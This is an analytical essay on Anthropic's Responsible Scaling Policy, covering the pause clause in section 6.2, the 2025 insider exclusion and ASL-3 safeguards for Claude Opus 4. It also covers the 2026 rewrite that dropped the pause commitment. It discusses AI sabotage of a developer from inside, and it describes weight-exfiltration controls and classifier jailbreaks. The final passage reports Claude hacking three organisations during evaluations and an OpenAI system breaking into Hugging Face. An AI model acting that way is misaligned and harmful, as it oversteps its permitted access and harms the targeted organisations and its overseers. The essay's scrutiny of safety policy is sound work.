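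The gap looks like an oversight. In March, Anthropic rewrote section 5 to apply to an upgrade to "the Required Safeguards" instead of "the ASL-3 Required Safeguards", the wording in the October text. Deleting "ASL-3" from the opening sentence of section 6.2 as well would have solved most of the problem. Anthropic may have expected to rewrite the clause when it described ASL-4, and the omission had no practical effect until a model came near either of the higher thresholds. But Anthropic had written section 6.2 for cases where tests reveal a danger before the company is ready, and it could not assume it would have time to amend the policy first.

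### The insider exclusion in May

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic has to be highly protected against most attempts to steal a model's weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. Version 2.2 changed the footnote that sets out the exceptions for employees.

In the March text, as in October, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee recruited and trained by a foreign intelligence service. In May, it limited the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

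Under the new footnote, an insider is "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of their technical skill. A skilled hacker in the accounts department who can't get such access is therefore a basic insider. The two definitions overlap, because an employee who has no access now but could request it fits both.

Excluding insiders who work for a state changed little, because since October 2024 the main text had already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising insiders. The larger change was to exclude employees with access who work for themselves or for someone other than a state. Corporate spies remained on the list of attackers that Anthropic must stop, but one of the most obvious ways for them to steal the weights is to bribe an employee with access.

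Even with this exclusion, the main text of the security standard called for Anthropic to minimise and monitor access to the weights. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic also intended to remove lasting high-privilege access to the weights, require more than one person to authorise access, and test its defences against simulated insiders. The exclusion meant that Anthropic could meet the standard even if these controls would not stop an employee with access.

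### The reasons for the exclusion

In the changelog, Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that calls for ASL-3 security. The danger at CBRN-3 is that many people get a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who might be able to steal a model would not significantly change the risk.

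Anthropic may be right about which is more likely. But the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the danger, because one thief can publish the weights for everyone. Suppose 100 employees have access, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The figures are invented, many thieves would sell the weights privately or keep them, and a large model is expensive to run. Even so, a small group can matter a good deal when one leak is enough. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak after discovering it but can't recall weights that strangers have copied.

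Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at AI R&D-4 is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. If so, the ASL-3 Security Standard is an odd main safeguard for this threshold, because the same reasoning would justify dropping most of the standard, not just the part about insiders with access.

The exclusion might also matter for sabotage itself. An AI system that does a researcher's work may need a researcher's permissions, including access to systems that process weights. Rules that require a second person's approval for an action, or a record of who opened which file, can restrict both such a system and a dishonest employee. Anthropic could impose these rules on AI systems separately, but it didn't make them a requirement for being ready.

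The new wording has the advantage that access is much easier to check. The old phrases "most insider risk" and "highly sophisticated" were vague, so an auditor would have struggled to say whether Anthropic had met the standard. And since ASL-3 security was never meant to stop the most capable attackers, Anthropic had to decide which attackers to exclude. But it could have chosen a clear standard that excluded fewer of them, for instance by requiring that no employee could copy the weights alone.

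### A lower bar and a shorter pause

To see how a change to a footnote can affect a pause, suppose that Anthropic will finish its defences against outside hackers on 1 June, against employees without access on 1 July, and against employees with access on 1 October. It meets the security standard on the latest date that counts. If a model turns out to need the standard on 1 July, the delay is as follows:

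- If employees with access count, Anthropic is ready on 1 October. For three months it must protect the existing model in some other way, and pause pretraining on any model at least as capable.
- If they don't count, Anthropic is ready on 1 July. There is no delay, and section 6.2 never applies.

Removing a group from the list cannot delay Anthropic's readiness, and it makes Anthropic ready sooner if the defences against that group would have been finished last. The example assumes that the old standard covered all employees with access except state agents. Anthropic had promised to deal with only "most" insider risk, so the true difference may be smaller.

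Critics' main objection in May 2025 was that Anthropic appeared to have weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The amendment took effect about a week before Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had not yet met the older standard, the amendment spared it from having to use interim measures or pause training.

The timing is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. The company might have noticed that the footnote was too vague to apply while preparing to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic could have settled the question by stating in the changelog whether it could have met the older standard, but it gave only general reasons about risk.

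### What Anthropic disclosed

Critics also complained that Anthropic had made these changes quietly. Anthropic records amendments in the changelog at the end of the policy and on a public web page with a short entry for each version.

| Change | Changelog | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests in advance | Stated, with a reason | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic no longer expects to need protection against states for an entry-level AI researcher | Only as "additional detail" on safeguards | The same |
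| The software-task checkpoint is no longer a deadline for specifying safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Stated, with reasons | Stated |

Anthropic disclosed the dropped promise in the March text's changelog no later than two days after the text took effect, since a copy saved on 2 April 2025 already contains the entry. But on the web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" the thresholds, and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider them without mentioning the old commitment it replaced. Someone who followed the policy only through that page would not have learned that the old commitment was gone. The page now links to a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1.

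Anthropic was more open about the insider exclusion. On the web page, under 14 May, it quoted the older, narrower exclusion beside the new one, so a careful reader could see that the standard had weakened. It called this a "minor revision", which is a matter of opinion. More seriously, neither entry explains what "sophisticated" means. Most readers would take it to mean unusually skilled spies, but under footnote 11 of the policy it covers any employee who can request access to the systems that process the weights.

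## How the clause was applied to models released in 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the May version of the policy took effect, and used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. If those safeguards had been late, section 6.2 would have governed the company's response. In its accounts of the release, Anthropic reported no pause in training and no delay.

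### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes tests that can show a model is below a threshold from tests that can show it is above one. Anthropic mostly used the first kind. A poor result on one of these tests is enough to clear a model, but a good result leaves open whether the model is dangerous.

To test for CBRN-3, the weapons threshold that calls for ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of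 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore on the safe side of the lower bar, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule the threshold out. This was sensible, because the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the far ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as

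50 / 38 ≈ 1.3

or as high as

76 / 12 ≈ 6.3.

Both ends of the range are unlikely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. However, every participant made critical mistakes, including those who had help from Opus 4.

The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for evidence of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

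Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 safeguards because it judged that the model had not reached CBRN-3. The judgement also involved some discretion. Sonnet 4 improved plans by a factor of 1.70, well below the threshold, but the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. On the virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, and Anthropic could clear a model on that test alone only if it scored below 0.50.

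### A precaution or a requirement

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the decision on Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk, but had not ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't show that it hadn't. The system card lists ASL-3 as the standard "required" for Opus 4, which is closer to the policy than the wording of the launch announcement. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement, says the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which makes the upgrade sound voluntary.

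The difference matters for the pause commitment because late safeguards would have triggered section 6.2 if the upgrade was required. If it was voluntary, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 while it finished the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had finished evaluating the model, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Without those safeguards, it would have had to finish the evaluation first or find a substitute. Preparing them early therefore probably prevented a delay, which is how defenders of the 2023 policy had said a conditional pause should work.

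### The safeguards Anthropic switched on

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the preparations to the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous model. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold not to need the ASL-3 standard, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic decided to apply that standard to its next and most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it.

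The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, paid outsiders to report ways to get around the classifiers, and planned to fix serious weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted users could get exemptions from some blocking.

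At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic prioritized biological weapons because it thought they could have the largest consequences, such as a pandemic, and it was considering whether to extend the classifiers. That priority was reasonable, but it is less clear that classifiers for one kind of weapon meet a standard that applies to four, even with the model's trained refusals and Anthropic's other monitoring. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the safeguards were sufficient. If they had decided otherwise, section 6.2 would have applied.

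Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to model weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. By then, 5.2 per cent of employees worked on security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that Anthropic had expected the standard to require.

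The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. To take an invented example, if a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes an hour can leave, a thief needs 100 hours to copy them, which gives the security team about four days to notice. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and expected to need time to get the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. These admissions suggest that Anthropic met the standard with little time to spare, but they don't show that it failed to meet it, because the standard did not require perfection.

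### When was the security ready?

The security safeguards had to be ready by the release on 22 May, but section 6.2 could have applied much earlier, during training. In its launch documents, Anthropic did not say when it met the ASL-3 Security Standard, when it finished pretraining Opus 4, or when the two executives decided that the model needed stronger safeguards, so the order of these events is not public.

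A few clues narrow the possibilities. Anthropic said in October 2024 that many of the planned security measures were already in place. It trained Opus 4 on web data as of March 2025, so some of the training took place that month or later. It also tested versions of the model from various points in training, so its testers may have seen worrying results well before May.

In its 14 May text, Anthropic also wrote that ASL-2 was "appropriate for all of our current models". Taken literally, this means it had not yet decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But "current models" may refer only to models already on sale, or the sentence may be left over from an earlier version.

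The wording of Section 6.2 did not change that spring, so its requirements depended on the order of events. If, for example, Anthropic had met the security standard on 1 May and the executives had decided on 10 May that Opus 4 needed that standard, there would have been no gap and the clause would have required nothing.

If Anthropic had decided on 10 April, there would have been a three-week gap during which it would have needed an interim measure for the weights and would have had to pause pretraining of any model at least as capable as Opus 4. The clause did not make clear whether reinforcement learning on Opus 4 itself could continue.

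Anthropic might also have had alarming test results in April but not made a decision until May. Unlike the 2023 text, section 6.2 would have let training continue in the meantime. So even if Anthropic complied with section 6.2, it may have trained Opus 4 for some time without the security that the model turned out to need.

The evidence about deployment is clearer. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. A working version therefore already existed, and Opus 4's release did not need to wait for one. The public evidence doesn't establish whether Opus 4's training should have waited for the security measures.

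### The next thresholds

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4. It judged that Opus 4 was well short of both CBRN-4 (serious help to a state weapons programme) and AI R&D-4 (full automation of an entry-level researcher's job).

The evidence on CBRN-4 was weaker than this confident conclusion suggests. A specialist spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help experts design new biological threats, and thought any help was unlikely to be substantially concerning. Opus 4 also scored 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, about the same as Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. But that test had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic treated the result only as weak evidence. Comparing each model with the previous one can also miss gradual progress towards the threshold.

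In tests for the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems, below the warning level of more than half. It passed the warning level on a separate data-cleaning task, but Anthropic then no longer considered that task useful for ruling out the capability. All the researchers in an internal survey agreed that the model could not do an entry-level colleague's job.

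Anthropic did not repeat the full round of tests for its next two upgrades. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition for a full round. Anthropic still ran automated tests, but no trials with people and no new tests with government partners. It found the model below the ASL-4 thresholds in every field it tested and kept the ASL-3 safeguards.

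Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, reports much the same. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 ASL-3 protection too, because it did better than Opus 4.1 on many tests, and judged that it remained well below the ASL-4 thresholds. Anthropic trained it on web data up to July 2025, so at least part of its training came after the company had activated ASL-3 security. This makes the question about timing much less serious for Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.

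Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced five days later that it had determined the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had noted the same difficulty for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

When Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. But when it found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out for Opus 4.6, it still concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which is harder than showing that it probably hadn't crossed. Subjective evidence can meet that standard, but the public announcement alone doesn't show that it did.

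The practical difference may have been small. If Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case about misaligned goals. Instead, it published a report that covers similar ground, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it wrote this one to keep that promise, not because it accepted that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

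| Model | CBRN-4 | AI R&D-4 | Why section 6.2 required no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Ruled out | Ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards ready at release; position during training not public |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards already in place |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Well below the threshold | Well below the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards already in place |
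| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not covered in the February announcement | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | AI R&D-4 would have required only ASL-3 security, already in place, and an affirmative case |

A different finding about whether any later model had reached AI R&D-4 would not have led to a pause under section 6.2, because Anthropic already met the only security standard that threshold required. A model that reached CBRN-4 would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which section 6.2 did not mention. Once Anthropic had activated ASL-3, the clause could apply again only if those safeguards stopped working or the company couldn't extend them to a new model. The absence of a pause after May 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how willing Anthropic was to stop.

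### Did Anthropic ever use section 6.2?

Anthropic announced no interim measure or stronger restriction under section 6.2 for any of these models. Its policy page, where it logs policy changes and some decisions about particular models, lists none either.

How much we can infer from this silence depends on the measure. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model, its customers would have noticed within hours, so it almost certainly didn't. But outsiders could not have seen it move weights to an isolated network or pause a training run for two weeks. Section 6.2 required the executives to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about interim measures, but not to tell the public. Anthropic could therefore have used the clause while training Opus 4, and complied with it in full, without anyone outside the company knowing.

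## The 2026 rewrite and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including Section 6.2, with version 3.0, which has no equivalent section and no general commitment to pause. Anthropic said the new version was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make the company's decisions more transparent.

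Anthropic also changed the aim of the policy. Under the older versions, it tried to keep the risk from its models acceptable. Under version 3.0, it tries to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms "from the perspective of the world at large". A company could meet the new aim with a model it considered dangerous, as long as it thought the world would be worse off without that model.

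### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Version 3.0 centres on a table that lists, for each dangerous ability, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, though it will use them to guide its research and lobbying.

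The following table compares three of these abilities with the closest thresholds in the May 2025 text.

| Ability | May 2025 text | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapon | Both ASL-3 standards | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
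| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Both ASL-4 standards expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's level SL4 |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and published reports | The same argument for attackers backed by leading states and for malicious insiders, and an argument that the AI itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

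SL4 is the second-highest level on a scale of security published by the research organisation RAND.

GovAI found that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment but had not lowered its existing safeguards. The table supports this for existing models, since Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic weakened its commitments on safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025 it required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. In version 3.0, it recommends a comparable level of security to the industry and plans to explore ways of achieving it itself.

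Anthropic describes many of its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It will publish whether it meets these goals, and will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. This gives staff a reason to finish the work, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if they don't.

Some of the recommendations are stricter than anything in the earlier texts. For a model that automates AI research, a developer would need controls strong enough to restrain its own chief executive. Anthropic thought the best way to implement such rules was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments were good enough. At the time, no third party had authority over all of them.

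### What replaced section 6.2

Several duties disappeared with section 6.2. Anthropic no longer has to replace a missing safeguard with a substitute that gives the same assurance, or to withdraw a model or delete its weights if it can't find a substitute. It also doesn't have to pause pretraining when a new model becomes as capable as one it can't yet secure. The rewrite left out the drills for pausing training and the promise to prepare staff for a pause.

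Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. For each kind of threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do about development and deployment.

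Section 6.2 required Anthropic to take certain actions if the risk was too high, but the rules for Risk Reports mostly require explanations. If a model's remaining risk is high, Anthropic must acknowledge this but may continue if it judges the benefits large enough.

Version 3.0 also drops the earlier testing schedule, under which Anthropic promised to test a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Anthropic must now discuss a significantly more capable model when releasing it to the public, and a riskier internal model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. A model may therefore become dangerous during pretraining, before either deadline applies.

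The new procedure is stronger in one respect. Anthropic might argue that a model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous, an argument it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Under section 6.2, the two executives only had to share their plan for interim measures with these bodies. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

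This approval could be a serious check, since the Trust is external to the company. But it is required only if someone at Anthropic decides that the argument about competitors played a "major role", and executives who wanted to avoid a vote could base their case mainly on benefits. The approval is also attached to the Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't issue with every model. Anthropic did not explain whether the board and the Trust must approve a release that falls between two reports.

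### When Anthropic must delay

The only remaining commitments to delay are in Appendix A, which is about competitors. They depend on what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic would test only for AI research, and would count a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

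Appendix A covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | When a delay may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | When Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
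| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and to delay development and deployment as needed | When Anthropic matches them, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay is necessarily required |

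If Anthropic has no significant lead, it has to delay only if all the relevant competitors are careful and it is less careful than they are. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors develop highly capable models within a few weeks of one another, and only one of the competitors can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures, neither commitment requires it to delay, even if it can't make a strong argument for its own model.

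This is probably the most important case, because it describes an ordinary race. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic did not define "soon" or "significant lead", but if a competitor a few months behind counts as close, the commitment for a company in the lead will rarely apply.

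When the 2026 delay commitment applies, the delay may shrink Anthropic's lead until the commitment no longer holds. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards anything over three months as a significant lead. If it stops work completely and its nearest competitor keeps going, its lead shrinks by a month every month. After about three months the lead is no longer significant, and Anthropic may resume whether or not it can argue that the risk is contained. Under the 2023 text, a training pause lasted until the required safeguards were ready, however long that took.

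Anthropic has also moved the burden of proof. Since 2024 it had treated a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its lead or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty now counts against delay rather than in favour of stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Competitors have good reasons to keep their unreleased models and security arrangements secret.

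The two commitments to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model could greatly help someone build a biological weapon and still fall outside these commitments because it is a poor AI researcher. Under the May 2025 policy, weapons thresholds could trigger a pause or a withdrawal. Under Appendix A they can't, although Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help build such weapons.

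Anthropic did not name a separate judge for Appendix A. The general rules leave development and deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also makes "judgment calls" on how to interpret the policy. External reviewers must examine the Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important parts. They can publish their disagreements, which would embarrass Anthropic if it had exaggerated how close its competitors were, but they can't order a delay.

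Appendix A makes some sense as a form of conditional cooperation, since each company might be willing to delay if it knew that the others would too. By stating its conditions in public, Anthropic gives careful competitors a reason to disclose their safety work, and they can check Anthropic's own Risk Reports. But the arrangement only works if every relevant developer takes part, and Anthropic can't force them to.

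### Changes since February 2026

In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic added a statement to Appendix A that the commitments do not prevent it from taking other precautions. It wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. On its policy page, Anthropic said that it had always had this freedom and that the new text only made this clearer.

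The addition helps prevent the misreading that Anthropic may pause only in the listed scenarios, but it is a very weak commitment. A company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it, and Anthropic named no event after which it must even consider one. In the changelog, Anthropic described the same sentence in weaker terms, as a statement that it "may consider" pausing.

Version 3.1 also changed the meaning of "highly capable", which changed the trigger for a delay. A model now counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic finds either that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automated research. Anthropic defined such an acceleration as progress at least twice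 as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, with a plausible case that automation was a substantial cause and that the trend could lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it may sound. Anthropic gave the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, which is a ninefold improvement. Two such years in one would be

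9 × 9 = 81

times. Doubling the productivity of every researcher would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as computation.

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the commitments to delay. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic kept the table of scenarios but narrowed the trigger again. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem "likely", where before it only had to be possible.

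For example, suppose AI progress once ran at 10 units a year without help from AI. Chips then become scarce, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI's help, but with it the rate is 11. This meets the test for speed in version 3.1, because 11 is more than twice 5, but not the one in version 3.4, which also requires progress to reach 20, twice the original rate.

Anthropic's reason was that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research faster and faster. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged. This is a reasonable way to judge when progress is about to accelerate sharply. It's a less convincing way to decide when a company should delay, because a model that does most of a leading laboratory's research is difficult to control whatever the total rate of progress.

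The question may soon matter in practice. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI assistance. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because well-specified tasks are only part of what a model can do, and METR's year-on-year comparison isn't the one the policy uses. Even if Anthropic had crossed it, the company would have to delay only if the facts about its competitors matched the conditions in Appendix A.

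Version 3.4 was still the text in force in mid-August 2026, and it is the latest version known.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic justified the new structure as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The result could be a more dangerous world than if nobody had paused.

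The argument holds even if Anthropic's models can cause harm. Suppose three companies are about to build equally capable models, and only Anthropic takes much care. If Anthropic stops for a year, the other two still build theirs, and the public faces most of the same danger. Customers, researchers and influence over future rules may also move to the less careful companies, so the pause may increase the risk from their models while removing the risk from Anthropic's.

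Whether the pause is worthwhile then depends on which effect is larger, and version 3.0 estimates neither. A pause might also slow the other companies by reducing the pressure on them to keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thought it gave Anthropic more power to pull other companies towards better practices. If being ahead does accelerate the field, giving up the lead would have a benefit that version 3.0 leaves out of its argument.

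Anthropic added that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This leaves open why it needed to remove the commitment, since in 2024 it had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor went dangerously ahead without them. Anthropic might reply that an exception is a poor way to handle what it expects to be the normal case. But an exception would require the company to pause until it could show that the special circumstances existed, while version 3.0 lets it continue until it can show that they don't.

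In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described the general dilemma in similar terms. Refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, he wrote, while building it too fast would be reckless. In November he still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

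That assurance is the closest Anthropic's recent statements come to the old commitment, and it applies regardless of what competitors do. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believed Anthropic could build AI safely, or why he would notice and stop if it couldn't. Anthropic had at least a partial answer in the earlier texts, which tied particular test results to particular safeguards. Amodei's promise depends on a change in his or Anthropic's beliefs, and he did not name any result that would change them.

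Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Anthropic objects only to pausing alone, its recommendations to the industry are a serious attempt to bring about a joint pause when one is needed. But the collective action problem explains less of Anthropic's position than version 3.0 suggests if the company would object to a joint pause too.

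### Was a promise broken?

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's February rewrite broke a promise that other people relied on. He had a good deal of evidence that Anthropic had made that promise. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced its policy as a public commitment, and it had singled out the pause when it described the policy to the British government.

There is also evidence that people relied on the commitment. In 2023, Evan Hubinger told people who wanted a pause that policies like this one were the best way to get it. Amodei later wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He did not name the pause commitment among those practices, but people who choose an employer for its safety practices have a fair complaint when it withdraws an important one.

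Defenders of the rewrite reply that Anthropic never promised to pause alone in all circumstances. The 2023 policy included an emergency exception, the 2024 policy included a broader one concerning competitors' actions, and the board could amend either document. On this view, anyone who relied on an unconditional pause had not read the policy carefully. Holden Karnofsky gave a similar defence.

The power to amend the policy is a weaker reply than the exceptions. Anthropic's board had the authority to approve version 3.0, but this shows only that the company followed its procedure. People may still have had good reason to expect the commitment to last. Similarly, a shop may change its refund policy whenever it likes, but someone who bought a coat last week because of the old policy would reasonably feel cheated if the shop changed it before she returned the coat.

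The exceptions reduce what the 2026 rewrite gave up, some more than others. Under the 2023 text, ordinary competition was no excuse for not pausing, so Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone in almost any realistic case. From October 2024, it had an excuse if a competitor behaved dangerously enough, and it could also avoid a withdrawal by finding a substitute. By February 2026, the promise was therefore much weaker than many of its admirers thought.

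The earlier commitment was still a promise, and Anthropic described it as one. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If anything, this description overstates the 2024 commitment, because it leaves out the exception for competitors. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic never meant to bind itself alone.

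Anthropic is probably best described as having withdrawn a conditional promise through a procedure it had always reserved the right to use. Before the rewrite, it had to stop or find an equally good substitute unless it could justify an exception, whereas afterwards it could usually continue if it explained why. Mowshowitz is right that this is a major loss for anyone who had counted on the old rule. GovAI's finding suggests that the immediate damage was limited, since the rewrite did not right away change the safeguards on the models customers were using.

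### The stops of 2026

From 23 July 2026, five months after removing the commitment, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises. This pause lasted several weeks and affected only part of training. Anthropic described both measures in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

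The background was a series of evaluations that had gone wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its systems had broken into Hugging Face.

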